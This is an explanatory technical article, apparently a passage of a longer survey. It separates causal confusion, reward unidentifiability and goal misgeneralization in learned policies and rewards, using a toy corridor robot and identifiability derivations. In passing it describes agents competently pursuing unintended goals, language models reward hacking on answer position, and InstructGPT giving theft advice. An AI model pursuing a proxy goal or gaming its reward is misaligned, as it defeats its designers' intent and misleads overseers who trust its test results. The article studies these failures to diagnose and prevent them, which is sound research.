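# Telling apart causal confusion, reward unidentifiability and goal misgeneralization

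## Three failures that can look the same from outside

Robots, game-playing programs and language-model assistants learn what to do from examples of good behaviour, people's judgements or a numerical score. Any of them can pass every test its builders run during development and then behave badly when circumstances change. Researchers have three names for ways this happens. Causal confusion means that the system's output depends on something that accompanied the right answer in the training data without causing it. Reward unidentifiability means that the training data fit several accounts of what the system should aim at, and more data of the same kind would not show which is right. Goal misgeneralization means that the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The remedies differ, so it matters which one has happened, and watching the system fail is often not enough to find out.

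### Policies, rewards and ways of learning them

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. In a self-driving car, the policy might be a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle. A reward function assigns each state or step a number measuring how good it is, and reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to make the sum of those numbers large. The true reward is the reward function that captures what the designer or demonstrator wants, which may differ from the one written into the code.

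Often nobody can write the reward down, which leaves roughly two options. Behavioural cloning does without a reward and uses records of what an expert saw and did to train a policy that predicts the action from the observation, much like a classifier. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same records to look for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour was good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two motives for IRL back to Ng and Russell's founding paper of 2000: to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent something to maximise. A reward is also a more compact description of behaviour than a policy, and it can in principle transfer to new environments. For example, "get to the coin" still makes sense in a building with a different floor plan, whereas a list of which way to turn at each spot does not.

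To infer a reward from behaviour, an IRL method needs an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest behavioural model is that the expert acts optimally. Another, which allows for mistakes, is that the expert chooses valuable actions more often than poor ones.

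Preference learning infers a reward function from comparisons. A person looks at two stretches of behaviour, A and B, and says which is better. The learner then fits a reward function that makes those judgements likely. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) uses a standard formula, in which the probability that the person prefers B is $e^{r(B)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, where $r$ is the total reward of each stretch. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward as if it were the real one.

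Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets later. The world may change, with new roads, new users or a coin in a new place. But a policy can also cause the shift through its own actions, even if the world stays the same. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) stress that a cloned policy trains on situations created by the expert's actions, then has to cope with those created by its own.

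### What each failure is a property of

Causal confusion is a property of a fitted function. A function is causally confused if it relies on inputs that accompany the target without causing it. De Haan and colleagues, who also use the term "causal misidentification", explained how such inputs arise in imitation learning. What the expert saw and did a moment ago affects what is visible now, so the present observation contains traces of the last action, such as a brake light on the dashboard. Because experts tend to continue what they are doing, those traces predict the next action fairly well.

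Good prediction from records is therefore weak evidence that the function depends on the causes of the expert's actions. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) separates the causal question of how the expert's action would change if someone set the current state directly from the deployment question of how the learned policy will behave where the data arise in a different way. How often the expert took each action in each recorded state does not answer the causal question, because other recorded variables can contain information about context that the learner never saw.

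Tien and colleagues found the same fault in learned rewards as in learned policies. They call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has low test error but a policy that maximises it scores poorly on the true reward. The problem remains with larger models. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists causal misidentification among the persistent challenges for reward models used to train language models. In imitation learning, *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reviews the work since 2019 that does not assume a known causal graph, and describes much of it as diagnosis plus heuristic or environment-specific fixes.

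Reward unidentifiability is a property of the data together with the assumptions about them. Let $f$ be the behavioural model, so that $f(R)$ is the behaviour of an agent whose reward is $R$. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, every demonstration fits $R_1$ and $R_2$ equally well. This definition doesn't involve the learner, so a bigger network or a longer training run cannot help. A different environment or a different assumption about the demonstrator can help, because either one changes which rewards give the same behaviour.

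*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of reward unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability never affects behaviour. For example, an agent that counts its reward in cents acts just like one that counts in dollars. Unidentifiability is experimental when two rewards agree on the behaviour seen so far but call for different behaviour in some other environment, so only this kind can make a robot go to the wrong place.

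Goal misgeneralization is a property of how a policy behaves under distribution shift. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) say that it occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise some other reward. For example, the agent might steer round every obstacle to the wrong destination. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible, such as when it gets stuck in a corner. They were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, using video games such as CoinRun.

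A second definition from the same year, by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization*, covers any learning system, not only reinforcement learning. It also requires that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, or quick to tune towards it. In both definitions, a "goal" is a task that the behaviour accomplishes well, and it need not be stored anywhere inside the network. Attributing a goal can take extra testing. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains a simulated mouse to find cheese, then scores the trained policies again using a reward for reaching the corner, which was not used in training. If the corner score stays high where the cheese score falls, incompetence is a poor explanation for the failure.

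### Why people mix them up

A held-out test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so it contains the same correlations, and a system that relies on them passes. The cloned policies of de Haan and colleagues had almost no error on unseen expert data but still performed badly when put in control. In the main experiment of Tien and colleagues, the learned rewards got about 93 to 98 percent of unseen comparisons right, but the policies trained on them were poor. If two rewards are tied on the training demonstrations, both will also explain new demonstrations perfectly. An agent with a misgeneralized goal still collects its full reward on new levels where the old correlation holds.

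All three failures appear when the correlation breaks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that has to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book stands free and vertically if another book lies on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background went together with the horizontal pull. When every test had a white background, the policy succeeded only 44 percent of the time. It often pulled horizontally when a book lay on top, and that book fell. Someone who sees only the falling book could say that the network relies on the wrong part of the image, that the demonstrations didn't determine which rule to follow, or that the robot is skilfully carrying out the wrong task.

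Guessing the wrong cause can lead to the wrong fix. Demo-SCORE, an automatic method for cleaning training data, learns to tell failed states from successful ones, and it appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book. Another method, Cupid, traced them to the demonstrations that caused them, which were the horizontal pulls in front of white. After retraining on a rebalanced dataset, the policy succeeded 84 percent of the time.

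The names overlap too. Shah and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralization with an assistant that books flights. It learns from two bookings by a traveller named Alice, who both times chose a non-stop night flight over a cheaper flight with a stop. Alice hates stops, dislikes flying at night and would rather pay less. The assistant looks for weights on price, stops and night flying that reproduce her choices, and happens to settle on weights under which she *enjoys* high prices and night flights. It then picks the flight Alice would like least from the next list. This is reward unidentifiability by the definitions above, because her bookings don't include a choice between two non-stop flights at different prices, which would have exposed the error.

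They also apply the label "goal misgeneralization" to a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, which is a clear case of causal confusion. The classifier fits their definition, which requires only that the feedback was correct and left more than one goal open. But you can't tell from the label what to repair. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) uses the same label for language models that trained on questions whose correct answer was option A and came to pursue the position instead of the content. It would be equally accurate to say that the models' output depends on an irrelevant feature.

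Reward unidentifiability can also lead to goal misgeneralization. Suppose that an intended objective and a rival have the same optimal policies in every training environment, but that in some environment outside training, every policy that is optimal for the rival does very badly by the intended objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training may return any capable agent that is optimal on the training environments, it may return one that pursues the rival. Such an agent looks faultless in the training environments but can fail outside them. The proof shows only that this can happen. Which agent training produces in practice depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues had earlier traced some goal misgeneralization to experimental unidentifiability,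 though less formally.

Researchers disagree about whether all this makes the three a single problem. Tien and colleagues draw at least one clear distinction between them. In goal misgeneralization, the correct reward was present throughout training, whereas in their experiments the policy trained on an incorrect reward.

### A robot in a corridor

This invented example is much simpler than anything in the literature. A corridor has 21 cells, numbered from the left. A robot starts each run at cell 11, where a gate holds it for ten steps and then opens. In training, a coin always lies at cell 21, ten steps to the right. At each step the robot can go left, stay or go right. It observes its own cell, the gate, the coin and a panel light that shows its previous action. The light is dark at the start of a run and after staying, green after a step right, and red after a step left. A demonstrator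 who wants the coin waits ten steps for the gate to open, then walks the ten cells to the coin.

In the first case, a behavioural cloner trained in this world might learn to repeat whatever the light shows. That rule matches the demonstrator at every step of a run except the one at which the gate opens, so the cloner scores very well on the demonstrations. When it runs on its own, the light starts dark and the robot stays where it is. The light is still dark when the gate opens, because the robot has just stayed, so the robot stays again and never leaves cell 11. The coin and the corridor are unchanged, but the robot's own actions now control the light.

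A cloner won't necessarily learn this. The gate is a better predictor than the light, but a network may learn to rely on the light if it is easier to detect. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in a real system, a drone policy that copied its own last velocity command. When its builders withheld that input, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

An IRL learner is given the same demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, and it has two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end of the corridor. Every demonstration fits both. If the learner picks the reward for reaching the right end, a robot that plans with it will perform flawlessly in the training corridor. But if the coin is moved to cell 5, the robot will still walk to cell 21.

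A reinforcement learner gets no demonstrations. It earns one point when it touches the coin, and it learns by trial and error to go right. The reward is correct throughout. When the coin is at cell 5, this robot too walks from the gate to cell 21 and earns nothing.

The reinforcement learner and the IRL learner's robot would be hard to tell apart on film. If the light happens to be green at the start of a run, the cloner also pushes against the gate until it opens and then continues to the right end. All three robots then stand at cell 21 while the coin lies at cell 5, though each has a different fault.

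### Three questions that separate them

Unlimited data of the same kind would not settle the matter for the IRL learner, because a million more walks to cell 21 would fit both rewards as well as the first one did. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that several rewards can remain consistent with a source of data "even in the limit of infinite data". More data would not help the reinforcement learner either, as long as the coin stays in the same place. The cloner's data, however, already contain evidence against its rule of relying on the light, because every demonstration includes the step at which the gate opens, where that rule gives the wrong answer. It is less certain whether a given network would use this evidence. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, policies that could see the previous action needed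 many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did.

The words "of the same kind" matter in that question. For a standard class of IRL problems, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent results showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics remove the ambiguity that one set leaves. A "no" doesn't always call for action. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment it came from. They can't guarantee this for a new environment. The question can be answered without a trained model, which is a great practical advantage.

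One test is to change an irrelevant input and see whether the output changes, which requires access to the fitted function. If the light switches from green to dark while the cloner is walking and nothing else changes, the cloner stops. The other two robots don't react to the light. They have the opposite defect, because moving the coin, the one thing that should matter, doesn't change where they go. The same test works on a learned reward, by changing a feature that the people making the comparisons didn't care about and checking whether the score changes. Someone has to decide beforehand which inputs are irrelevant, which is much harder for a camera image or a paragraph of text than for a panel light.

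Scoring the bad behaviour on the signal that the policy was trained on separates the two robots that the light could not. The reinforcement learner was trained on a reward for the coin, and its walk to cell 21 earns nothing under that reward. The other robot maximises the reward that the IRL learner inferred, and the same walk earns the maximum under that one. The fault therefore lies in the first robot's policy and in the second robot's reward, and retraining the second robot on the same reward would only produce the same walk again. Langosco and colleagues use this test to distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, where a designer writes down the wrong reward and the unintended behaviour scores highly on it. A high score therefore indicates a fault in the reward, but not whether someone wrote the reward badly or a learner inferred it badly.

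The cloner is trained to match the demonstrator's actions. When the gate is open and the light is off, the demonstrator walks, so staying counts as an error, but it barely affects an average over whole runs.

Outside a toy world, the answer may not be on record. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the people who compared its answers during training would have rated such advice poorly, this looks like goal misgeneralization. But their instructions put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred answers that gave the advice, in which case the model was doing what its training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were probably quite noisy, and Shah and colleagues left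 the case undecided.

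## Checking before training whether the data can determine the reward

A designer can work out before training whether more demonstrations of the same kind would determine the reward. Small cases can be worked out by hand, and larger ones need some linear algebra. The check is worthwhile because if more demonstrations wouldn't determine the reward, the designer knows not to collect more of the same data when the robot performs poorly, which would be the most natural response.

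### Writing the test down

The first step is to write down how the data depend on the reward. For demonstrations, the behavioural model $f$ does this by mapping each reward to a policy. For judgements about which behaviour is better, $f$ would return a ranking instead. The second step is to group all possible rewards so that $R_1$ and $R_2$ share a group exactly when $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. Skalse and Abate call this grouping the invariance partition of $f$. The data can identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

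How much that matters depends on what the learned reward is for. So write down a second function $g$, which takes a reward and returns the thing that the designer will compute from it, such as the best policy for the building where the robot will work. The data are good enough if, for every pair of rewards,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

In words, any two rewards that the data cannot separate must lead to the same result in use.

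The same kind of data can pass this test for one purpose and fail it for another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two contrasting examples. Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers follow those routes on much the same roads as before, so $g$ is close to $f$. Economists in Denmark had a harder task because they estimated car buyers' preferences from behaviour under one very high tax on new cars, then computed what the buyers would do under other taxes. Two accounts of those preferences could predict exactly the same behaviour under the old tax but different behaviour under a new one.

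Later steps cannot recover information that an earlier step discarded. If two rewards lead to the same intermediate result, such as an estimate of how valuable each state is, anything the designer computes from that result will also be the same for both. So if a pipeline condenses its demonstrations before inferring the reward, the condensed data must still contain enough information to determine the reward.

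### What a noisy expert leaves open

For the commonest behavioural models, the groups have a known shape, and the derivation is short. Suppose that an expert in state $s$ picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and carrying on from there, and $\beta$ is the temperature, which measures how noisy the expert is. Near $\beta=0$ the expert almost always takes the best action, and with a large $\beta$ the choice is close to random. The values satisfy

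$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\beta),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $V$ is a smoothed version of the maximum over actions. The probability of action $a$ is then $\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big)$.

Now pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

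$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s).$$

This change is called potential shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. Guess that the new values are $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state also subtracts it from the smoothed maximum, so $V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s)$. The guess holds up, because

$$R'(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V'(s')]=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-\Phi(s)=Q'(s,a).$$

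*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that these equations have only one solution, so $Q'$ must be that solution. Since $Q'-V'=Q-V$, the expert chooses every action with the same probability as before.

Shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the action probabilities the same. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ give the same probabilities, then $Q_1-V_1=Q_2-V_2$. Set $\Phi=V_1-V_2$, so that $Q_2=Q_1-\Phi$. Substituting into $R_2=Q_2-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_2(s')]$ gives $R_2=R_1+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$, which is a shaping of $R_1$. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in economics and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) in machine learning. The argument also works with the ordinary maximum in place of the smoothed one, because subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from every action's value lowers both by $\Phi(s)$. Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal expert fit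 even more rewards, because they show only which action is best and not by how much.

With three actions, a reward table has three entries per state, and shaping leaves one free number per state. Even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy therefore leaves a third of the table's degrees of freedom undetermined. The expert's choices show how attractive each action is compared with the others in the same state, but not how much of that attraction comes from immediate reward and how much from where the action leads.

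### How shaping misleads when the dynamics change

Where an action leads can change. Suppose the gate in the previous section's corridor is already open, and the true reward is one point for every step the robot spends in cell 21. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and let $\Phi(s)$ be the cell number. In the middle of the corridor, the shaped reward then gives 1.8 more for pressing "right" than for pressing "left". This does no harm, because pressing "right" leads to a higher-numbered cell, where the term $-\Phi(s)$ cancels the advantage on the next step.

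Now suppose a mechanic swaps the motor's wires, so that pressing "right" moves the robot left. If the learner stored its reward as a table of states and actions, the table still gives 1.8 more for "right", but nothing offsets that advantage any more, so the best policy under the table is to press "right" everywhere. The robot goes to cell 1 and pushes against the wall forever, and it would leave even cell 21 if placed there. Under the true reward it would press "left", yet both rewards fit unlimited demonstrations from the old corridor perfectly.

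In general, moving a shaped table from old dynamics to new ones leaves an unwanted bonus of

$$\gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\Phi(s')]\big)$$

for each state and action. It vanishes if the dynamics stay the same or the potential is constant. It also vanishes if the learner stores the shaping as $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ and evaluates it on the state that the robot really reaches, since that form is harmless under any dynamics with the same discount factor. But the demonstrations don't determine which form the learner ends up with. Skalse and Abate therefore let rewards depend on the next state as well as on the current state and the action. Two such rewards can have the same average under one set of dynamics and different averages under another.

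### Which part of the ambiguity does harm

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about a reward into representational and experimental, and a designer can ignore the representational kind. They work with rewards that depend only on the state, and they prove that multiplying such a reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Before comparing two candidates, a designer can therefore subtract from each its smallest value and divide by its range. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), so these two rewards are equivalent. Any difference that remains between the candidates is experimental, meaning that it would change what the agent does in some environment.

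If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so no demonstrations can rule out a zero reward, however many environments they come from. Amin and Singh set this case aside by definition, counting an algorithm as successful if it recovers every reward that isn't constant.

The shaped table in the rewired corridor is an example of experimental unidentifiability. But representational ambiguity isn't always safe to ignore either. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who brings the same lasting concerns, such as safety or courtesy, to one task after another. The robot adds its estimate of those concerns to a known reward for the current task. In this setting, rescaling the estimate changes the robot's behaviour, and only adding a constant leaves it unchanged. Similarly, whether a reward is in cents or dollars matters only once an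 amount in dollars is added to it. Anyone who plans to combine a learned reward with a hand-written term, such as a penalty for energy use, needs to know the learned reward's scale.

### The corridor, worked through

In the original corridor, the choice between "coin" and "right end" has nothing to do with shaping. Let the coin reward be one point for first reaching the coin, minus 0.01 for every push against the shut gate. Let the right-end reward be one point for first reaching cell 21, with the same charge for pushing. Set $\gamma=0.95$. (Without the charge, pushing and waiting would be equally good while the gate is shut, and the demonstrator's waiting would be just one of several optimal courses.)

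Under the coin reward, the best course is to stay for ten steps and then walk right for ten. This earns the point on the twentieth step, for a discounted return of $0.95^{19}\approx 0.38$. Any push would lower the return, and any detour would delay the point. The calculation is the same under the right-end reward because the coin lies in cell 21. The two rewards agree in every situation that can occur in training, so they imply the same $Q$ and the same probability for every demonstration, whether the demonstrator is perfect or noisy. Each demonstration therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged.

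If we add one level with the coin at cell 1, the best step when the gate opens is left under the coin reward and right under the right-end reward. If the demonstrator is optimal, a single walk to the left rules out the right-end reward. A noisy demonstrator requires slightly more data. With $Q$ defined as the best total reward still attainable after each action, and $\beta=0.02$, a demonstrator who wants the coin steps left about 80 percent of the time when the gate opens. That step is about 22 times as likely under the coin reward as under the right-end reward, and each further step left adds to the evidence.

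The new level separates only the two rewards that someone thought to compare. A third reward, for reaching whichever wall is nearer to the coin, also fits both levels perfectly. Separating it from the coin reward takes another level with the coin in, say, cell 5. For the same reason, the shaping theorem doesn't fully settle whether a dataset is sufficient. Skalse and Abate assume that the demonstrator can reach every state, and they drop the states that no policy reaches. If the coin never moves in training, no policy reaches a state with the coin at cell 5, so the theorem does not cover that state. A designer therefore has to check both which situations the demonstrations include and what remains ambiguous within those situations.

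### When nobody knows how rational the demonstrator is

The analysis so far assumes that the behavioural model is known. Real demonstrators procrastinate, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, but it is hard to infer how rational they are from the same demonstrations used to infer their reward. The formula for the noisy expert shows a mild form of this problem. Doubling both $R$ and $\beta$ leaves $Q/\beta$ unchanged, so a person who cares twice as much and is twice as careless behaves in exactly the same way.

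Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that the problem is much worse when the planner, the rule $p$ that turns a reward into behaviour, is also unknown. The observed policy is $\pi=p(R)$, and neither $p$ nor $R$ is given. A walk towards the coin fits equally well a demonstrator who wants the coin and plans well, one who wants to avoid the coin and always picks the worst action for that aim, and one who wants nothing and walks right out of habit. All three reproduce $\pi$ exactly in every environment where the demonstrator could be observed.

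A preference for simplicity doesn't select the sensible explanation. Measure the simplicity of a pair $(p,R)$ by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running $p$ on $R$ produces $\pi$, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The "habit" explanation is about that short, because its planner ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$, and its reward is zero everywhere, so it is always about as simple as the simplest explanation. The correct explanation may well be longer, since it has to describe the person's wishes and biases separately, while $\pi$ fixes only their combined effect. Skalse and Abate likewise summarise the theorems as showing that a learner that prefers joint simplicity always faces degenerate solutions.

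The usual reply is that modest normative assumptions are enough. If we assume that people choose actions that serve their aims more often than actions that defeat them, we can rule out the demonstrator who hates the coin. If we also assume that people aren't indifferent to everything, we can rule out the creature of habit. This reply is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what one can learn from behaviour and simplicity alone. Behavioural data can't confirm these assumptions, because they concern which parts of the behaviour count as aims and which as mistakes.

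The main disagreement is about how much the assumptions have to settle. It is easy to rule out a demonstrator who always does the opposite of what they want. It is much harder to say whether someone who keeps smoking wants to smoke or wants to stop and fails, and assuming that people are roughly sensible doesn't decide it. Kang proves a precise version of this ambiguity for the noisy expert. One model attributes the variation in a person's choices to private tastes that fluctuate from moment to moment, another attributes it to a preference for varying one's actions, and recorded behaviour provides no statistical way to tell them apart. Inferring accurate reward values is harder still. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error about the demonstrator's discount factor or about the dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also report that a 2019 attempt to learn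 the behavioural model from data, as a separate step, ran into considerable practical difficulties. So modest assumptions are probably enough to determine the direction of someone's preferences, but not their strength.

The demonstrator's beliefs are another unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from August 2026, describes the economists' version of the task as recovering a person's reward, discount factor and beliefs about the consequences of actions from the same choices. Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices. Suppose the coin is at cell 1 and the demonstrator walks right. The demonstrator may want to reach the right end, or may want the coin and believe it is still in cell 21. Placing the coin at cell 1 therefore separates the two rewards only if the demonstrator can see the coin, or if someone knows what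 the demonstrator believes.

### Demonstrations in more than one environment

The most direct remedy is to watch the same demonstrator under different conditions. Suppose that a noisy expert acts under two sets of dynamics, or with two discount factors, while the reward stays the same. A rival reward survives both sets of demonstrations only if it is a shaping of the true one in each. There must then be potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ with

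$$\Phi_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[\Phi_1(s')]=\Phi_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[\Phi_2(s')]\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, these are $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. Suitable constant potentials always solve them and only add a constant to the reward. There are no other solutions exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, and the demonstrations then determine the reward up to a constant. Anyone who knows both sets of dynamics can compute this rank before collecting any demonstrations. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that several environments reduce the ambiguity, and the rank condition specifies how different two environments must be to determine the reward up to a constant.

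In the corridor, demonstrations with the wires swapped would meet the condition, and so would demonstrations with the wiring unchanged but a second discount factor. In the second case, the equations make $\Phi_1(s)-\Phi_2(s)$ equal to $\gamma_1\Phi_1(s')-\gamma_2\Phi_2(s')$ whichever action the robot takes. Staying and stepping right lead to neighbouring cells, so $\gamma_1\Phi_1-\gamma_2\Phi_2$ has the same value in neighbouring cells, and hence in all of them. Then $\Phi_1-\Phi_2$ is constant too, and if $\gamma_1\neq\gamma_2$, both potentials must be constant. A demonstrator can't adopt a new discount factor on request, but a known chance that the run will end after each step has the same effect as lowering the discount factor.

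This remedy removes only the ambiguity due to shaping. If the coin is in cell 21 in both environments, the coin reward and the right-end reward still agree in every situation that occurs, even if the rank is perfect. The remedy also requires knowing the dynamics and the discount factors, and mild errors in these do a lot of damage.

### Letting the learner choose what to watch

The available environments may not be the informative ones. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that if the learner can choose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, it can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible in a small, logarithmic number of experiments. If it has to choose from a fixed list of environments, repeatedly picking the one expected to be most informative is close to the best strategy.

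A year later, Amin and colleagues gave a particularly simple construction. They pick a reference state and fix its reward at zero. In every other state, the demonstrator chooses between staying forever and moving to the reference state for good. The demonstrator stays only if the state's reward is at least zero, and leaves only if it is at most zero. They then add a known positive or negative amount to each state's reward and ask again, so that each answer halves the range in which the original reward can lie. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine each one to within about a thousandth. The number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration includes an answer for every state.

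This result requires a perfectly optimal demonstrator and complete freedom to rearrange the world, and few applications have either. But the idea also applies in more limited settings. The level with the coin at cell 1 is the same kind of test, and a designer can choose it by looking for situations where the remaining candidate rewards imply different optimal behavior.

In games, the choice of what to observe matters more, because a player's behaviour also depends on the other players. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds with some noise. In one of their examples, a ranger plans patrols and a poacher decides where to go. Suppose the ranger patrols one of two sites each day, with equal probability. One poacher gains 10 at an unpatrolled site and loses 10 at a patrolled one, while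 another gains or loses 2. Each site is worth zero on average to either poacher, so both choose at random, and no amount of observation would tell them apart. If the ranger instead patrols the first site four days out of five, the two sites are worth −6 and 6 on average to the first poacher, and −1.2 and 1.2 to the second. The first poacher will hardly ever visit the heavily patrolled site, while the second will still go there sometimes.

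Bergerault and colleagues prove that there are games in which watching one fixed pair of strategies can't guarantee a good strategy for the leader, however many observations the learner collects. This is a stronger result than showing that the reward can't be recovered exactly, because the leader needs the reward only to choose a strategy. They instead choose the leader's strategies so that the follower's responses reveal more about its reward. After $K$ interactions, the leader's loss is of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features in the follower's reward. They also show that on the hardest games no method can do better than order $\sqrt{d/K}$, so the dependence on $K$ is nearly optimal, though a gap remains in the dependence on $d$. These guarantees cover one-step games played repeatedly with known features, and they assume a form for the noise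 in the follower's choices that real poachers may not match.

### Correcting the robot as it goes

Often nobody can choose the tasks. A household robot, for example, must handle whatever comes up, and a person corrects it when it does something wrong. For this setting, Amin and colleagues bounded the number of corrections instead of trying to identify the reward. The robot keeps track of the region of rewards that are still possible and acts on the reward at its centre. If the result is worse than the best possible by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, the person shows the robot what it should have done. That demonstration rules out the half of the region on the wrong side of the centre. The robot then encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and continues from the ellipsoid's centre.

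Each correction multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown quantities in the reward. This reduction is small when $d$ is large, but the reductions compound and limit the total number of mistakes to order $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

An adversary could, for example, present the same corridor forever. The robot would never learn whether the coin or the right end matters, but it wouldn't make any more mistakes either. The first time the coin appears at cell 1, the robot might walk to cell 21, receive a correction and drop the right-end reward. Learning from corrections in this way works well when mistakes do little harm and someone notices them. The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not their severity, so it is little help when the first mistake could be serious, as in a fast-moving car.

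### Assuming more about the reward

If no new demonstrations can be collected, assumptions about the reward can narrow the set of possible rewards. Economists have long assumed that the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor, is known, and they usually set it to zero. Kang reproduces Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this assumption determines the rest of the reward table. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost comes from outside the data.

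Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true in the environment that supplied the data, but in a new environment it matters whether the declared value is correct. Suppose again that the true reward is one point for each step in cell 21 with $\gamma=0.9$, and that an analyst declares that staying put earns nothing anywhere. The only shaping consistent with this has a potential of 10 in cell 21 and zero elsewhere, so pressing "right" in cell 20 earns 9 points. With the wires swapped, the robot would earn the most by shuttling between cells 19 and 20, collecting 9 points on every round trip and never entering cell 21.

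Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In the corridor this is enough, since only a constant potential keeps the shaped reward the same for all actions in a cell. But the assumption is false there, because the small penalty for pushing the shut gate depends on the action. Adversarial IRL (2017) is designed to separate the reward from the potential automatically. According to Kang, it removes the ambiguity only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the environment is suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

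Newer work assumes some other kind of simplicity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores until it gets thirsty and then looks for water. It searches either for the reward that fits the data with the fewest changes or for one built from the fewest features. The first method finds the smallest number of changes exactly and efficiently. In a transfer test, the researchers learned a feature-based reward in an open 5-by-5 grid and used it in a grid with barriers and in another with sticky cells. The resulting policies came close to those of the true reward in both grids, and beat those from two earlier methods.

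These tests started from the expert's exact policy. Estimating the policy from demonstrations took a surprisingly large amount of data for such a small grid. In experiments where the reward changed five times within 50 steps, the first method needed 8 million demonstrations to find every change in every trial. With 1 million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. A shortage of data at least led to a simpler reward rather than a more complicated one. But a preference for simplicity can't make up for missing evidence. In the corridor, "reach cell 21" is arguably simpler than "reach the coin", since it doesn't depend on where the coin is.

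### Acting on every reward that remains

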